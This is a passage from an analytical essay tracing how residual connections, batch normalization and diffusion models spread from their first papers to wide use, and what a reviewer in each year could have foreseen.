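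Their May 2015 paper already contained the main finding about depth. On images of handwritten digits, plain networks got much worse as the number of layers rose from 10 to 100, while highway networks remained trainable. In July, *Training Very Deep Networks* (Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber, 2015) added that training had not stalled in pilot runs with more than 1,000 layers.

The work on highway networks had not shown that great depth improved accuracy. Its best CIFAR-10 result, an error of 7.54 percent, came from a network with 19 layers, while a thinner one with 32 layers had an error of 8.80 percent. In December, He and colleagues pointed out this gap and described highway networks as "concurrent" work, although they had appeared seven months earlier.

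Jürgen Schmidhuber has argued ever since that his group deserves the credit. His *Who invented deep residual learning?* (2025) gives a timeline of the idea. According to *Five Months in Munich*, akmaier's essay on these claims, the timeline starts in June 1991, when Schmidhuber's student Sepp Hochreiter submitted a thesis that proposed residual connections with a weight of exactly 1 to keep gradients from vanishing.

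The mathematics partly supports Schmidhuber. The July paper begins with a more general formula, in which one gate multiplies H(x) and a separate gate multiplies x. Fixing both gates at 1 gives a residual connection. But the paper then makes the gates add up to 1 "for simplicity", which rules out that case. The closest remaining setting is one half for each gate, which gave 12.35 percent error in the 2016 tests. Learned highway-style gates did better, but even the best starting value gave 8.70 percent error, and some values made training fail. Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber deserve credit for showing that very deep networks can be trained with learned shortcuts. The Microsoft team found a simpler form that worked better and showed that the added depth was useful.

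### From photographs to translation and Go

The first important use outside vision came within a year. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (September 2016) describes the same trouble with depth in ordinary stacks of LSTMs, which worked well up to 4 layers, barely at 6 and very poorly beyond 8. With residual connections, Google's engineers could use 8 layers in both the encoder and the decoder. A month later, *Neural Paraphrase Generation with Stacked Residual LSTM Networks* (2016) used them to reword sentences, citing the degradation problem as the reason. By 2018 the most successful recurrent translation systems used residual or highway connections extensively, according to *The Best of Both Worlds* (2018).

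The original transformer has a residual connection around every attention step and every small network that follows one. When researchers later applied the transformer to images and other data, they kept the residual connections.

DeepMind measured the effect in the board game Go. Its program AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing against itself, used a network of 20 residual blocks, and later 40. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, October 2017) compared this design with the convolutional one in the earlier AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Both kinds of network were trained on the same set of games and then played against each other. The residual design rated over 600 Elo points higher, and a 600-point lead means winning about 97 percent of games. The residual network was also deeper, so the gain reflects both the added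 depth and the shortcuts that made it usable.

Ten years on, the ResNet paper ranks first in *The most-cited papers of the twenty-first century*, an analysis for *Nature* by Pearson, Ledford and colleagues (2025). Bela reports that its citation count ranges from 103,756 to 254,074, depending on the database. Citations are a rough guide to how broadly residual connections are used, though. Many of the citing papers probably just used a ready-made ResNet to process images, while people who build on the transformer use residual connections without necessarily citing the ResNet paper.

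Uzwyshyn's *The Invisible Architecture of Knowledge* quotes Kaiming He's comment to *Nature* that before ResNets "deep learning was not that deep". He was describing the obstacle his team had removed, so we can't infer from the remark whether he expected the method to spread so far.

### What a reader could have known in 2015

In the introduction to "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition", He and colleagues list their contest wins, then call the residual principle "generic" and write that they expect it to be "applicable in other vision and non-vision problems".

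This is a strong statement of generality for vision, because the paper already included a second task with a large gain. It is weaker outside vision, because "non-vision" doesn't name a field and the paper had no experiments on text, sound or games. "Attention Is All You Need" named images, audio and video, but gave no positive reason to expect success there. The ResNet forecast is still better supported, because the difficulty that residual connections addressed was not specific to images. Srivastava and colleagues had already produced the same difficulty in fully connected networks, which take their input as a plain list of numbers and have no image-specific structure.

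The sentence deserves little weight. Suppose that 80 percent of papers that introduce true multipliers contain one like it, as do 40 percent of other papers. If one paper in 1,000 introduces a true multiplier, about one in 500 papers with such a sentence does. The highway papers contain a similar claim, that H may be convolutional or recurrent, but highway networks never became standard.

The evidence around the sentence was much more informative. Residual connections removed an obstacle that others had already documented, added no parameters, and worked with existing software. They were also easy to test. A reviewer who doubted the word "non-vision" could have added shortcuts to a deep stack of LSTMs and seen the result, as Google's engineers more or less did. The usefulness of residual connections was stated for vision, and a reader could have inferred it for deep networks in general. Their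 importance to large language models was harder to foresee because the transformer did not yet exist.

Keeping the December paper private would have achieved little, because the highway network papers were already public and their formula needs only a small change to become y = F(x) + x.

### Attempts to replace the plain sum

One weakness of the plain sum is that each layer's share shrinks as the running total grows, because every layer adds its output with the same weight. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), the team behind Kimi, a Chinese family of language models, calls this dilution.

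Hyper-Connections, which Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2024, replace the single running total with several parallel ones. The network learns how to mix them (*Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, 2026). Unrestricted mixing brings back the danger of repeated multiplication. If each layer enlarged the totals by 10 percent, they would be about 300 times as large after 60 layers.

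Xie and colleagues at DeepSeek addressed this in *mHC* (2025) by restricting the mixing. No weight can be negative, and every row and column of the weight table must add up to 1. If two totals are 4 and 2, and each is replaced by 90 percent of itself plus 10 percent of the other, they become 3.8 and 2.2. The sum is still 6, so mixing alone cannot make the signal explode.

Kimi's Attention Residuals go further and drop the equal weights. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the input to layer l as

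a_l = Σ α_l,i v_i

where v_0 is the network's original input, v_i is the output of layer i, and the weights α come from a softmax. This is the weighted average from the 2014 translation paper, applied to earlier layers instead of words. Storing every layer's output takes a lot of memory, so a cheaper version groups the layers into blocks and keeps one sum for each completed block.

At least two language models from 2026 use these designs. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model with four parallel totals and a modified version of DeepSeek's method. Its developers changed the scaling because repeated amplification could produce extreme values in deep networks. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model that uses Attention Residuals in blocks of eight layers.

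The plain connection is still the usual choice. *mHC-SSM* (May 2026) calls residual connections "ubiquitous" in current large language models. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, May 2026) found in a controlled comparison that none of four replacements beat the plain connection. The new designs also keep much of the original. AliceAI's model still adds up the outputs within each block, and DeepSeek restricts mixing to preserve the nearly unchanged path that made residual networks trainable in 2015.

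## Batch normalization: a fast success with a disputed explanation

The residual networks of December 2015 relied on batch normalization to keep their internal numbers in a steady range. Two Google researchers had published the method ten months earlier, and within about three years most deep learning models used it. Their explanation of why it works has since been disputed. Large language models now use a descendant of the method rather than the original.

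### Rescaling each mini-batch

At each training step, the computer runs a mini-batch, often a few dozen examples, through the network before adjusting the parameters. A setting called the learning rate controls how big the adjustments are. A high learning rate can make training much faster, but in a deep network a small change in an early layer may grow as it passes through the later ones, until the values become unmanageably large.

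Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, added a correction inside the network. Suppose that one unit in a layer produces the values 1, 3, 5 and 7 for the four examples in a mini-batch. Their mean is 4. Their variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 5, so the standard deviation is √5, or about 2.24. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. In symbols,

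x̂_i = (x_i − μ) / √(σ² + ε)  and  y_i = γ x̂_i + β

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance over the mini-batch, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The network learns γ and β along with its other parameters, so it can undo the normalization where that helps. With γ at 2.24 and β at 4, the output is 1, 3, 5 and 7 again.

If training made the layer's weights ten times larger, the unit would produce 10, 30, 50 and 70, but the normalized values would not change. The larger weights would also receive gradients ten times smaller, which slows the weights' growth. Both effects make a high learning rate less dangerous.

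The result for each example now depends on the other examples in its mini-batch. This is a problem when the finished network processes a single photograph. Each unit in a fully connected layer would then have only one value, which equals its own mean, so the normalized result would always be 0. Ioffe and Szegedy therefore switched after training to fixed estimates of the mean and variance, based on many training mini-batches. IEEE's *Batch normalization* describes a mismatch between the two sets of statistics as a frequent cause of "silent accuracy loss".

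### Where the factor of 14 came from

Ioffe and Szegedy tested the method on Inception, Google's image classifier at the time. The original network needed 31 million training steps to reach 72.2 percent accuracy on ImageNet.

| Version | Learning rate, relative to the original | Million steps to 72.2% | Best accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1 | 31.0 | 72.2 |
| With batch normalization only | 1 | 13.3 | 72.7 |
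| With batch normalization and other changes | 5 | 2.1 | 73.0 |
| With batch normalization and other changes | 30 | 2.7 | 74.8 |

The abstract's figure of 14 times fewer steps comes from the third row. Batch normalization alone gave a factor of 2.3. The rest came from the higher learning rate and other changes, such as shuffling the training images more thoroughly and removing dropout, which reduces overfitting by randomly switching off parts of the network. Batch normalization did much to make the higher rate possible, since the original network's parameters grew beyond what the computer could represent when the researchers trained it at that rate. Training steps are a fair proxy for computation here, so the compute-equivalent gain was somewhere between 2.3 and 14, depending on how many of the other changes we attribute to batch normalization.

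According to *BatchNorm ten years on*, a viewer's notes on Ioffe's 2025 talk, batch normalization cut Inception's training time from thirty days to fifteen, and higher learning rates then cut it to three.

An ensemble of six batch-normalized networks had a top-five error of 4.82 percent on the ImageNet test set, compared with 4.94 percent for the best earlier result. The Inception network never did better than guessing when it used sigmoids, an older kind of unit, but the same design reached 69.8 percent accuracy with batch normalization.

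### The dispute over why it works

Ioffe and Szegedy attributed batch normalization's success to a reduction in what they called "internal covariate shift". Each layer learns to work with the outputs of the layer before it. When training changes the earlier layer, those outputs change too, and the later layer has to readjust. Fixing the mean and variance of those outputs should give the later layer a steadier input.

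Their direct evidence came from a small network that recognised handwritten digits. The inputs to one typical unit in its last hidden layer drifted much less with batch normalization. The normalized network also learned faster, but the experiment could not show that the steadier inputs were the reason.

While accepting an award at the 2017 NIPS conference, Ali Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy because researchers were better at finding methods that worked than at understanding them. Batch normalization was one of his main examples, according to a summary by CodyWild.

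In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested the explanation directly. They trained an image classifier with batch normalization and added random noise after each normalization step, constantly changing the noise's mean and variance. This made the layers' inputs less stable than in a network without normalization. The noisy network still trained almost as well as the ordinary normalized one and much better than the unnormalized one, which should not have happened if stability were the source of the benefit. The same amount of noise stopped the unnormalized network from training at all.

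Random noise may differ from the shift caused by training, so Santurkar and colleagues also measured how much one layer's gradient changed when they updated all the layers before it. By this measure, networks with batch normalization often had more internal covariate shift than those without it.

Their own explanation is that batch normalization makes the loss smoother. The gradient gives the best direction for a very small adjustment, but on a rough loss surface it may be a poor guide to a larger one. In their tests, gradients in the normalized network remained far more reliable over the length of a step, by a factor of nearly 100 early in training, which would explain why high learning rates work. Three other ways of rescaling the values performed about as well, even though they left the layers' inputs less stable than in an unnormalized network. The researchers concluded that batch normalization's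 success might be "somewhat serendipitous".

The smoothing explanation has some independent support. *Mean-field Analysis of Batch Normalization* (Wei, Stokes and Schwab, 2019) derived a flattening effect mathematically and used it to predict the highest workable learning rate, and its experiments roughly confirmed the prediction. But *PyHessian* (Yao, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) measured the curvature of the loss in more detail and found that batch normalization doesn't always make the loss smoother, especially in shallower networks. Santurkar and colleagues had also left residual networks out of their experiments, because their shortcut connections bring similar benefits and would have confused the comparison. Smoothing is better supported than covariate shift, but it probably isn't the whole explanation.

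Researchers are still proposing new explanations. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) attributes the benefit to control over the network's capacity, roughly how complicated a function it can learn. But *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) still gives the old explanation, that layer normalization reduces internal covariate shift.

Ioffe and Szegedy received the Test of Time award at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, in July 2025. Ioffe gave the award talk, subtitled "the right, the wrong, and the unexpected" (ICML's *Batch Normalization*, 2025). A viewer's notes describe him reviewing later research for and against the explanations. An AI-written review on Conference Intel's *Batch Normalization* page reports that he conceded the covariate-shift explanation was wrong and adopted the smoothing one. The review is weak evidence of his exact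 position, though it fits the subtitle.

### From batches to single words

Batch normalization works badly when mini-batches are small, because a mean and variance estimated from a few examples are unreliable. In *Group Normalization* (2018), Yuxin Wu and Kaiming He trained a 101-layer residual network with batch normalization and got an error of 22.0 percent with mini-batches of 32 images, but 31.9 percent with mini-batches of 2. Their alternative, group normalization, calculates the mean and variance within each image, and its errors were 22.4 and 23.0 percent respectively.

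Sequences cause a different problem, because a recurrent network needs separate statistics for each word position in a sentence. If the longest training sentence has 40 words, there are no statistics for the 41st word of a longer one.

In *Layer Normalization*, Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016) solved both problems by averaging over different numbers. Earlier, 1, 3, 5 and 7 were one unit's values for four examples, but in layer normalization they would be four units' values for one example. The arithmetic is the same, but the result no longer depends on the other examples, and the network does the same calculation in training and in use.

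The three researchers tested layer normalization on six tasks, mainly with recurrent networks. On one task, matching photographs with captions, the normalized model reached its best result in 60 percent of the time the original needed. But batch normalization did better in their preliminary tests on convolutional networks. They suggested that units responding to the edges of an image are rarely active, so averaging them with the rest distorts the statistics. Layer normalization became the most important version for language, but a reviewer who tested it only on photographs would have dismissed it.

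The transformer adopted layer normalization in 2017, and most language models have since moved to a simpler version. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, suspected that subtracting the mean was unnecessary. Their method, RMSNorm, only divides by the root mean square:

y_i = g_i x_i / √((x_1² + … + x_n²) / n)

where g_i is a learned scale. For 1, 3, 5 and 7, the root mean square is √21, or about 4.58, so the results before scaling are 0.22, 0.65, 1.09 and 1.53.

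"Root Mean Square Layer Normalization" tested RMSNorm on several networks, including a version of the 2014 translation system with attention. For that system, a thousand training steps took 399 seconds without normalization, 665 with layer normalization and 501 with RMSNorm, and the two normalized versions translated about equally well. Across all the models tested, RMSNorm reduced running time by 7 to 64 percent compared with layer normalization.

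Llama, Mistral and Qwen, three large families of language models, all use RMSNorm, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). A small drawback of leaving out the mean is that the range of a layer's outputs can become less stable, according to *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026). The paper also describes how to get layer normalization's exact result from RMSNorm in some parts of a network.

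### Transformers without normalization

In March 2025, Zhu, Chen and colleagues, including Kaiming He, removed normalization from transformers altogether in *Transformers without Normalization*. They had plotted the outputs of trained layer normalization steps against their inputs, and in the deeper layers the points formed an S-shaped curve. About 99 percent of the values lay on its nearly straight middle part, while the few extreme ones ended up much closer to the rest.

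The group replaced each normalization step with a function of that shape, which they called Dynamic Tanh:

DyT(x) = γ tanh(αx) + β

The tanh function is almost a straight line near 0 and levels off at −1 and 1. With α at 0.5, tanh(αx) turns 1 into 0.46, 7 into 0.998 and 50 into almost exactly 1. The network learns α, and the function needs no mean or variance.

Zhu and colleagues trained Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters using both RMSNorm and Dynamic Tanh. At 70 billion, the two versions had the same loss, 1.45, and the same average score on 15 language tests. In language models, however, Dynamic Tanh needed an extra learned scaling factor and different starting values for α. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, then searched for a better curve. Their choice, Derf, raised accuracy on ImageNet from 82.3 percent with layer normalization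 to 82.8, and on a set of DNA tasks from 86.9 to 87.3.

These results suggest another explanation, that normalization helps because it shrinks a few extreme values. It is unclear how much Dynamic Tanh differs from the normalization it replaces. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) derives a similar function that handles extreme values more like layer normalization does.

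### A forecast that missed

In February 2015, a reader had good reason to expect batch normalization to spread through image recognition, because it addressed a familiar difficulty and was easy to add to an existing network. The residual networks confirmed this by the end of the year. A reader could also have inferred that it would be useful in other networks without recurrence, because it acts on a layer's numbers whatever they represent, and the digit network had no image-specific structure.

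Ioffe and Szegedy also expected batch normalization to help recurrent networks, where they thought internal covariate shift "may be especially severe", and they planned to apply it there. Researchers did try it in recurrent networks, but layer normalization suited them better. Ioffe and Szegedy had considered calculating statistics from a single example, as layer normalization does, but rejected the idea because it discards information about the overall size of the values. The 2015 paper therefore hinted at the role normalization would play in language models, but a reader who trusted its reasoning would have looked for the wrong version.

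A reviewer who tracked only batch normalization would have recorded a multiplier mostly limited to image networks. Tracking the whole family of normalization methods shows its effect more accurately, because nearly every large network now contains one of them. But if any later method that steadies a network counts as a success, almost any forecast will eventually come true. The reviewer should therefore define the family on the day of the forecast, for instance as "methods that rescale the values inside a network using their own statistics". That definition includes layer normalization and RMSNorm but excludes Dynamic Tanh.

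It also helps to list what stops the current version of a technique from spreading. For batch normalization in 2015, the list would have included small mini-batches and sequences of varying length. Seventeen months later, "Layer Normalization" addressed both in its abstract, which would have been a clear reason to reassess the technique.

The wrong explanation did little harm to forecasts in 2015 of how broadly batch normalization would be useful, because the training curves were convincing without it. But it was a poor guide to which later normalization methods would succeed. Ba and colleagues used covariate shift to motivate layer normalization, which became widely used. *Normalization Propagation* (2016) started from the same explanation and also avoided mini-batch statistics, but its method never became standard. Anyone who took the explanation literally would also have wrongly expected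 RMSNorm to perform worse because it lets the mean drift. A reviewer could have chosen better among these methods by comparing them in the networks where they were meant to be used.

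## Diffusion: five years from first paper to wide use

A diffusion model generates new data, such as a picture, by starting from random noise and removing the noise in small steps. Diffusion models appeared in March 2015, a month after batch normalization, but attracted little interest until 2020, whereas batch normalization spread through image recognition within a year. DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion use diffusion to draw pictures from written descriptions. AlphaFold 3 uses it to predict the shapes of molecules, and some programs use it to control robot arms.

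Diffusion is a weaker example of a narrow-task technique than attention or residual connections. Its inventors tested it mostly on small images, but they presented it from the start as a general way to model data. It was clear to a reader in 2015 that the method was general, but there was little reason to think it would work well.

### Adding noise and taking it away

Suppose that a pixel's brightness runs from −1 for black to 1 for white. At each step, the computer shrinks the value slightly and adds a little noise:

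x_t = √(1 − β_t) x_{t−1} + √β_t ε

Here ε is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1, and β_t sets the amount of noise at step t. If the pixel is at 0.8, β_t is 0.02 and ε is 0.5, the new value is 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.14 × 0.5, or about 0.86. The shrinking stops the values from growing without limit as the noise accumulates.

Many small doses of this noise add up to one large dose of the same kind, so the computer can jump straight to any step:

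x_t = √ᾱ_t x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε

where x_0 is the original value and ᾱ_t is the product of (1 − β) over all steps up to t. The version that made diffusion popular has 1,000 steps, with β rising from 0.0001 to 0.02. Around step 370, ᾱ_t is 0.25, so the pixel keeps half its original value and gains noise with a typical size of 0.87. By step 1,000 only about 0.6 percent of the original value is left.

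Reversing the process is the hard part, and a neural network has to learn it. For each training picture, the computer picks a random step, adds the right amount of noise, and trains the network to predict that noise from the noisy picture and the step number. The loss is the average of

‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

where ε_θ is the network's prediction. Take the pixel at 0.8 again, at step 370, with ε equal to −1. The noisy value is 0.4 − 0.87, or −0.47. If the network predicts −0.9, the squared error is 0.01, and removing the predicted noise gives an estimate of 0.63 for the original pixel. A network could not guess this well from one pixel alone, but it also has all the others.

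To generate a picture, the computer fills a grid with pure noise and works backwards from step 1,000. At each step it removes a small part of the predicted noise and adds a little fresh noise. Outlines appear before fine details.

### An idea from physics

In *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (2015), Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues took the idea of diffusion from the physics of systems that are not in equilibrium, such as a drop of ink spreading through water. They wanted a model that could describe rich data, which simple statistical models can't, without the very large amount of computation that flexible models usually need. Each small diffusion step is simple enough to reverse, yet a long chain of steps can produce very complicated data.

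They tested the method on a spiral of points, handwritten digits, the small CIFAR-10 photographs, tree bark, and artificial pictures of overlapping circles called "dead leaves". They also trained it on strings of 20 zeros and ones with a one in every fifth place. For these strings, the noise flipped digits at random instead of changing brightness, and the model learned the pattern almost perfectly.

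The main measure was log likelihood, which is higher when a model assigns more probability to real test data. On dead leaves, the diffusion model set a record of 1.49 bits per pixel, up from 1.24. On the digits it scored 317 bits, slightly below the 325 of generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes fakes and another is trained to detect them. The conclusion describes an algorithm that "can learn a fit to any data distribution".

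The pictures were poor, and generating them was slow. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein recalled having to squint to see a truck in a coloured blob, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Physics Principle That Inspired Modern AI Art* (2023). He told the magazine, "I don't think at the time this was seen as exciting."

He still had broad ambitions for this kind of research. In the slides of a talk with the same title as the paper, Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues (2017) promise "novel modalities" and "unpredictable tasks", with brain recordings and breast scans among the examples. But they list these as benefits of learning from unlabelled data in general, so the slides are weak evidence that he expected diffusion in particular to beat other methods.

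### What changed by 2020

Yang Song, a Stanford student working on a different problem, made the next advance. In *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution*, Song and Ermon (2019) trained a network to estimate the "score", the direction in which a small change to a picture would make it more probable. Real photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel grids, and a network learns nothing reliable about the empty regions between them. Song and Ermon filled those regions by adding noise to the training pictures at ten strengths. They generated new pictures by starting with the strongest noise and moving gradually to the weakest.

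This is nearly the same method as diffusion. If the added noise is σε, the score the network must learn is −ε/σ, so a network that can predict the noise can also predict the score. Song told Quanta Magazine that he hadn't known about diffusion models, and that Sohl-Dickstein emailed him after publication to point out the connection. The paper does discuss the 2015 method, perhaps in a passage added later, and calls it "not very scalable" because training had to simulate thousands of steps.

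*Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) joined the two lines of work. Training on one random step at a time removed the objection about scale. Jonathan Ho had decided that only great-looking pictures would get other researchers' attention, and the model produced them. On CIFAR-10 it had an FID of 3.17. FID is a statistical distance between generated and real pictures, so lower is better. Song and Ermon's model scored 25.32, and the best adversarial network scored 3.26 without labels and 2.67 with them. On larger pictures the new model only roughly matched ProgressiveGAN, an adversarial network from 2017.

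In an ablation, the mathematically proper loss, which was close to the one from 2015, gave an FID of 13.51. Switching to the simplified loss, with no other change, improved the FID to 3.17. The simplified loss gives relatively less weight to nearly clean pictures, where the remaining noise is barely visible, and more to the harder steps. It also made the log likelihood slightly worse. Log likelihood was the main measure in the 2015 paper, so a reviewer who used it to follow diffusion would have recorded the decisive improvement as a slight decline.

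The 2020 network also used parts that did not exist when the diffusion paper appeared in March 2015. Its basic design, the U-Net, came out two months later. Self-attention came from 2017, as did the transformer's position codes, which the network used to encode the step number. Group normalization came from 2018. So part of the five-year delay was a wait for better networks. The rest looks more like neglect, since anyone could have tried the simpler loss earlier.

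### From pictures to robots and molecules

Researchers quickly overcame the remaining obstacles. The 2020 diffusion model needed 1,000 runs to produce a picture, while an adversarial network needs one. In October 2020, Song, Meng and Ermon showed in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* how to make generation 10 to 50 times faster without changing the training. By February 2021, *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* could cite two successful uses in audio.

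In May 2021 Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol at OpenAI produced better pictures than adversarial networks could, as *Semantic Image Synthesis via Diffusion Models* (2022) recounts. They used guidance, which steers each denoising step towards a chosen kind of picture with the help of a separate classifier. The 2015 paper had described the principle and used it to fill a hole in a picture of bark. Later that year Ho and Tim Salimans found a way to do without the classifier. The network predicts the noise twice, with and without the description c, and the program exaggerates the difference:

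ε̃ = ε_θ(x_t) + w (ε_θ(x_t, c) − ε_θ(x_t))

If the two predictions for a pixel are 0.2 without the description and 0.3 with it, and w is 3, the program uses 0.5. A higher w gives pictures that match the description more closely but vary less.

Latent diffusion, published in December 2021, reduced the computation required. A separate network first compresses the picture, and the diffusion model works on the compressed version. Stable Diffusion compresses a 512-by-512-pixel picture from 786,432 numbers to 16,384, a 48-fold reduction. DALL·E 2 appeared in April 2022, and Stable Diffusion followed in August as a model that anyone could download and run on a good home computer.

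Other fields adopted the method with few changes. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models for Styled Walking Synthesis* (2022) uses the simplified loss from 2020 to generate human movement, and *DiffSyn* (2025) uses it to plan how to make new materials. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) lists restoring, editing and segmenting images among the method's established uses.

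Robot control followed in 2022 and 2023. Diffusion Policy, a system from Columbia University, MIT and Toyota, starts with a random sequence of arm movements and denoises it into a useful one. It beat earlier methods by an average of 47 percent across 12 tasks. Diffusion suits this problem because there is often more than one good action. If half the human demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a network trained to predict the average will steer into it, while a diffusion model goes around one side.

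AlphaFold 3, released in May 2024, applies the same procedure to atoms, starting from random positions and denoising them into a structure. Because it works with individual atoms rather than the standard units of proteins that AlphaFold 2 used, it can also handle DNA, RNA and drug molecules. But the diffusion model sometimes produced neat structures for parts of a protein that have no fixed shape, so the developers added AlphaFold 2's predictions to its training data to discourage this.

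### Diffusion language models in 2026

Language is the main field where diffusion has not become standard. Most language models are autoregressive, which means they write one token after another. Noise is harder to define for words than for pixels, because there is nothing halfway between "cat" and "treaty". Sander Dieleman of Google DeepMind describes two ways around this in *Continuous diffusion language models* (2026). Researchers in 2021 corrupted the words directly by replacing them, and in 2022 others turned words into lists of numbers and added ordinary noise. The numerical approach nearly died out after 2023 and has only recently revived. Dieleman suspects that one reason for the decline was a May 2023 estimate that such a model needed 64 times as much training computation as an autoregressive one.

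In other words, diffusion had a compute-equivalent gain of 1/64 for text. The figure has improved since. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, trained about 1,700 models to re-examine a later estimate that diffusion needs 16 times the computation of autoregressive models. Their standard diffusion model needed 17.8 times the computation when scored the old way, on filling in words in random order, which it never does in use. Scoring the same models on the order they actually use lowered the figure to 12.8.

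Changes to the design helped more. Many current models generate text in blocks from left to right and use diffusion only inside each block. With a more efficient network and blocks of 32 tokens, the ratio fell to 7.8, and with blocks of 4 it fell to 3.0. But a model that generates four tokens at a time is close to an autoregressive one, so part of this drop comes from making the model less like a diffusion model. Wang and colleagues also made the comparison at 10^20 FLOP, about a millionth of what the largest training runs use.

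Developers accept the extra training that diffusion requires because it can write many tokens at once. They can also avoid most of that training by converting a finished autoregressive model. Google did this with DiffusionGemma, released on 10 June 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *Google open-sources speedy DiffusionGemma text diffusion model*). The conversion used less than a tenth of the original model's training tokens. DiffusionGemma fills a block of up to 256 positions with random tokens, keeps its high-confidence predictions, and replaces the rest with new random tokens, according to *Audio-Native Speech Recognition with a Frozen Discrete-Diffusion Language Model* (2026). Each block takes about 12 rounds.

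Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) compares DiffusionGemma with the original Gemma 4 model and with Mercury 2, a commercial diffusion model. The scores are percentages on tests of mathematics (AIME 2026), science (GPQA Diamond) and programming (LiveCodeBench).

| Model | Mathematics | Science | Programming | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, autoregressive | 88.3 | 82.3 | 77.1 | 303 |
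| DiffusionGemma, diffusion | 69.1 | 73.2 | 69.1 | 1,479 |
| DiffusionGemma, autoregressive | 84.2 | 79.8 | 71.4 | 204 |
| Mercury 2, high effort | 91.7 | 75.2 | 79.4 | 600 |

DiffusionGemma writes nearly five times as fast as Gemma 4 but scores 19 points lower in mathematics. Most of that gap disappears when DiffusionGemma writes one token at a time, so the main cause is writing in parallel. Mercury 2, another diffusion model, does well on hard mathematics, but Google measured its speed over the internet on unknown hardware, so that figure is hard to compare with others. Diffusion's speed advantage shrinks as a computer handles more requests at once. With one user, an autoregressive model leaves much of the chip idle, and diffusion uses that spare capacity. At about 32 simultaneous requests, autoregressive models begin to produce more text in total. Diffusion is therefore a serious option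 when a single user needs a fast reply, but it has not replaced autoregression as the usual method.

### How much a reader could have foreseen

The 2015 paper gets a strong "stated" grade for breadth because it gave a mathematical reason to expect the method to work on any data and tested it on two very different kinds. But several rival methods were just as general in theory, and adversarial networks produced better pictures. Diffusion's practical value was latent because it depended on a different loss function and better networks.

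A reader in June 2020 had much more evidence, and could have inferred that diffusion would be broadly useful. The equations work for any list of numbers, the 2015 paper had already applied the method to data other than images, and the results now matched those of the best competing methods. Ho and colleagues said only, and vaguely, that they looked forward to trying "other data modalities". They also suggested that diffusion suited images especially well, which hinted that other data might be harder. The success of text-to-image programs was harder to predict because it also required large collections of captioned images and networks that could interpret the captions.

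Ho did not foresee it either. "I'm not going to pretend I saw all this coming," he told Quanta Magazine.

### The authors' own forecast

The 2020 paper also contains a direct forecast, because NeurIPS required papers to include a statement of broader impact that year. The table compares the paper's specific predictions with later events.

| Prediction in 2020 | What followed |
|---|---|
| Fake images of prominent people for political purposes | In June 2023 Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign posted apparently AI-made pictures of Donald Trump hugging Anthony Fauci |
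| Models that reproduce the biases of internet data | The computer scientist Anima Anandkumar told Quanta Magazine that a diffusion app had sexualised many of its portraits of her |
| Creative uses in art, photography and music | DALL·E 2 had 1.5 million users by September 2022 |
| Better data compression | Researchers have built diffusion compressors, but no common file format uses one |
| Learning useful descriptions of data, for tasks up to reinforcement learning | Diffusion did reach robot control, but mainly as a way to generate movements |

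The statement predicted harms well, and it also warned that better models would make fakes harder to detect. But it was extending a known list of harms, which could equally have been attached to a paper on adversarial networks. Fake videos of celebrities had circulated since 2017, and the statement itself described the work as similar in scope to work on other generative models.

The statement does not mention sexual images of private people or of children, copyright, or biology, and nothing in it suggests how soon or how widely people would use the method. By January 2023, artists were suing the company behind Stable Diffusion over copyright. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reported thousands of AI-made images of child sexual abuse on a single dark-web forum. One statement by three authors can't settle how well researchers forecast in general, but it does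 suggest that an open question about "impact" will mostly draw answers about harms that people are already discussing. A reviewer might learn more by asking which other fields could use the method and what currently stops them.

### When to look again

If the method had been reviewed only once, in March 2015, reviewers would have seen a general method with toy results, poor images and slow generation, and could reasonably have approved it. Holding it back would probably have made little difference in the long run, since Song reached almost the same method four years later without knowing about the earlier work.

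With a list of obstacles like the one for batch normalization, the reviewer would still have known when to return to the paper. In 2015 the obvious obstacles were picture quality and speed. Quality matched that of the best adversarial networks in June 2020, and speed improved sharply that October. The 2019 paper was an earlier but less clear sign. Its method set a record on one measure of picture quality but had a worse FID than some adversarial networks, and the paper dismissed the 2015 method.

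If the trigger had been "a diffusion model matches the best adversarial network on a standard test", the second review would have started 26 months before the public release of Stable Diffusion. That is enough time to build detection tools or to discuss how to release such models. A trigger this specific also takes little effort to monitor, but the reviewer has to choose the right measure, because a trigger based on log likelihood would not have been met in June 2020.

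## Learning from human preferences: from simulated robots to chatbots

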